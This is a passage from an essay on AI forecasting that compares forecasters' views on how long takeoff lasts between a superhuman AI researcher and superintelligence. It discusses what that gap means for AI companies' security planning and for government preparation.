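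Something similar may be true of Kokotajlo and Lifland, because early dates tend to go with short gaps in the model they share. This could be checked in November, when the METR report led both of them to expect an SAR in 2027. If their two-year disagreement about the gap had been independent of the SAR date, they should still have been about two years apart on TED-AI. Instead, every author gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Someone at 35% could still have a median one or two years later than someone at 65%, so the check isn't decisive, but much of the April disagreement has evidently gone.

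It would be better to ask any two forecasters how long they would expect takeoff to last if an SAR arrived on the same date, say January 2028. Their answers would isolate their disagreement about takeoff speed. No pair in the table has published such answers. For sceptics such as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, they would be more informative than another median date.

Based on the available numbers, Cotra's argument explains the dispute with people such as Lambert and Erdil better than it explains differences among forecasters who already expect a short takeoff. Those forecasters have changed their minds mainly about when AI will automate research.

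### Can a plan count on years after research automation?

Christiano's advice to AI companies depends on the length of the gap. Constantin reports that he wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, because otherwise a rival could steal the methods of a company that slowed down for safety and race ahead. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fixing this would take months, possibly 6 to 12.

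Suppose the companies started that work only when they had an SAR, and it took 12 months. They would finish four years before ASI if the gap between the SAR and ASI were five years, but three months after ASI if the gap were nine months. This would be true whether the SAR arrived in 2027 or in 2035, so waiting for the SAR as a warning is safe only if the gap is long. A later SAR date gives people more time to prepare, but it helps only if they use that time before the SAR arrives.

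The length of the gap also affects how much a lead matters. Cotra points out that a country six months ahead in AI could end up centuries ahead in weapons if takeoff is fast enough. If physical technology keeps advancing at about its present rate, the same country would be only about six months ahead in weapons. The benefit of slowing AI down is uncertain for the same reason. In a fast takeoff, it might give people a year or two to adapt to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

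Mowshowitz argues that a plan should allow for the decisive events happening in 2027 and still work if they don't. Plans should likewise allow for both a short and a long gap between an SAR and superintelligence. A government that expects the gap to last years could agree now on what it would do if it had only months, and an AI company could improve its security before it automates its research.
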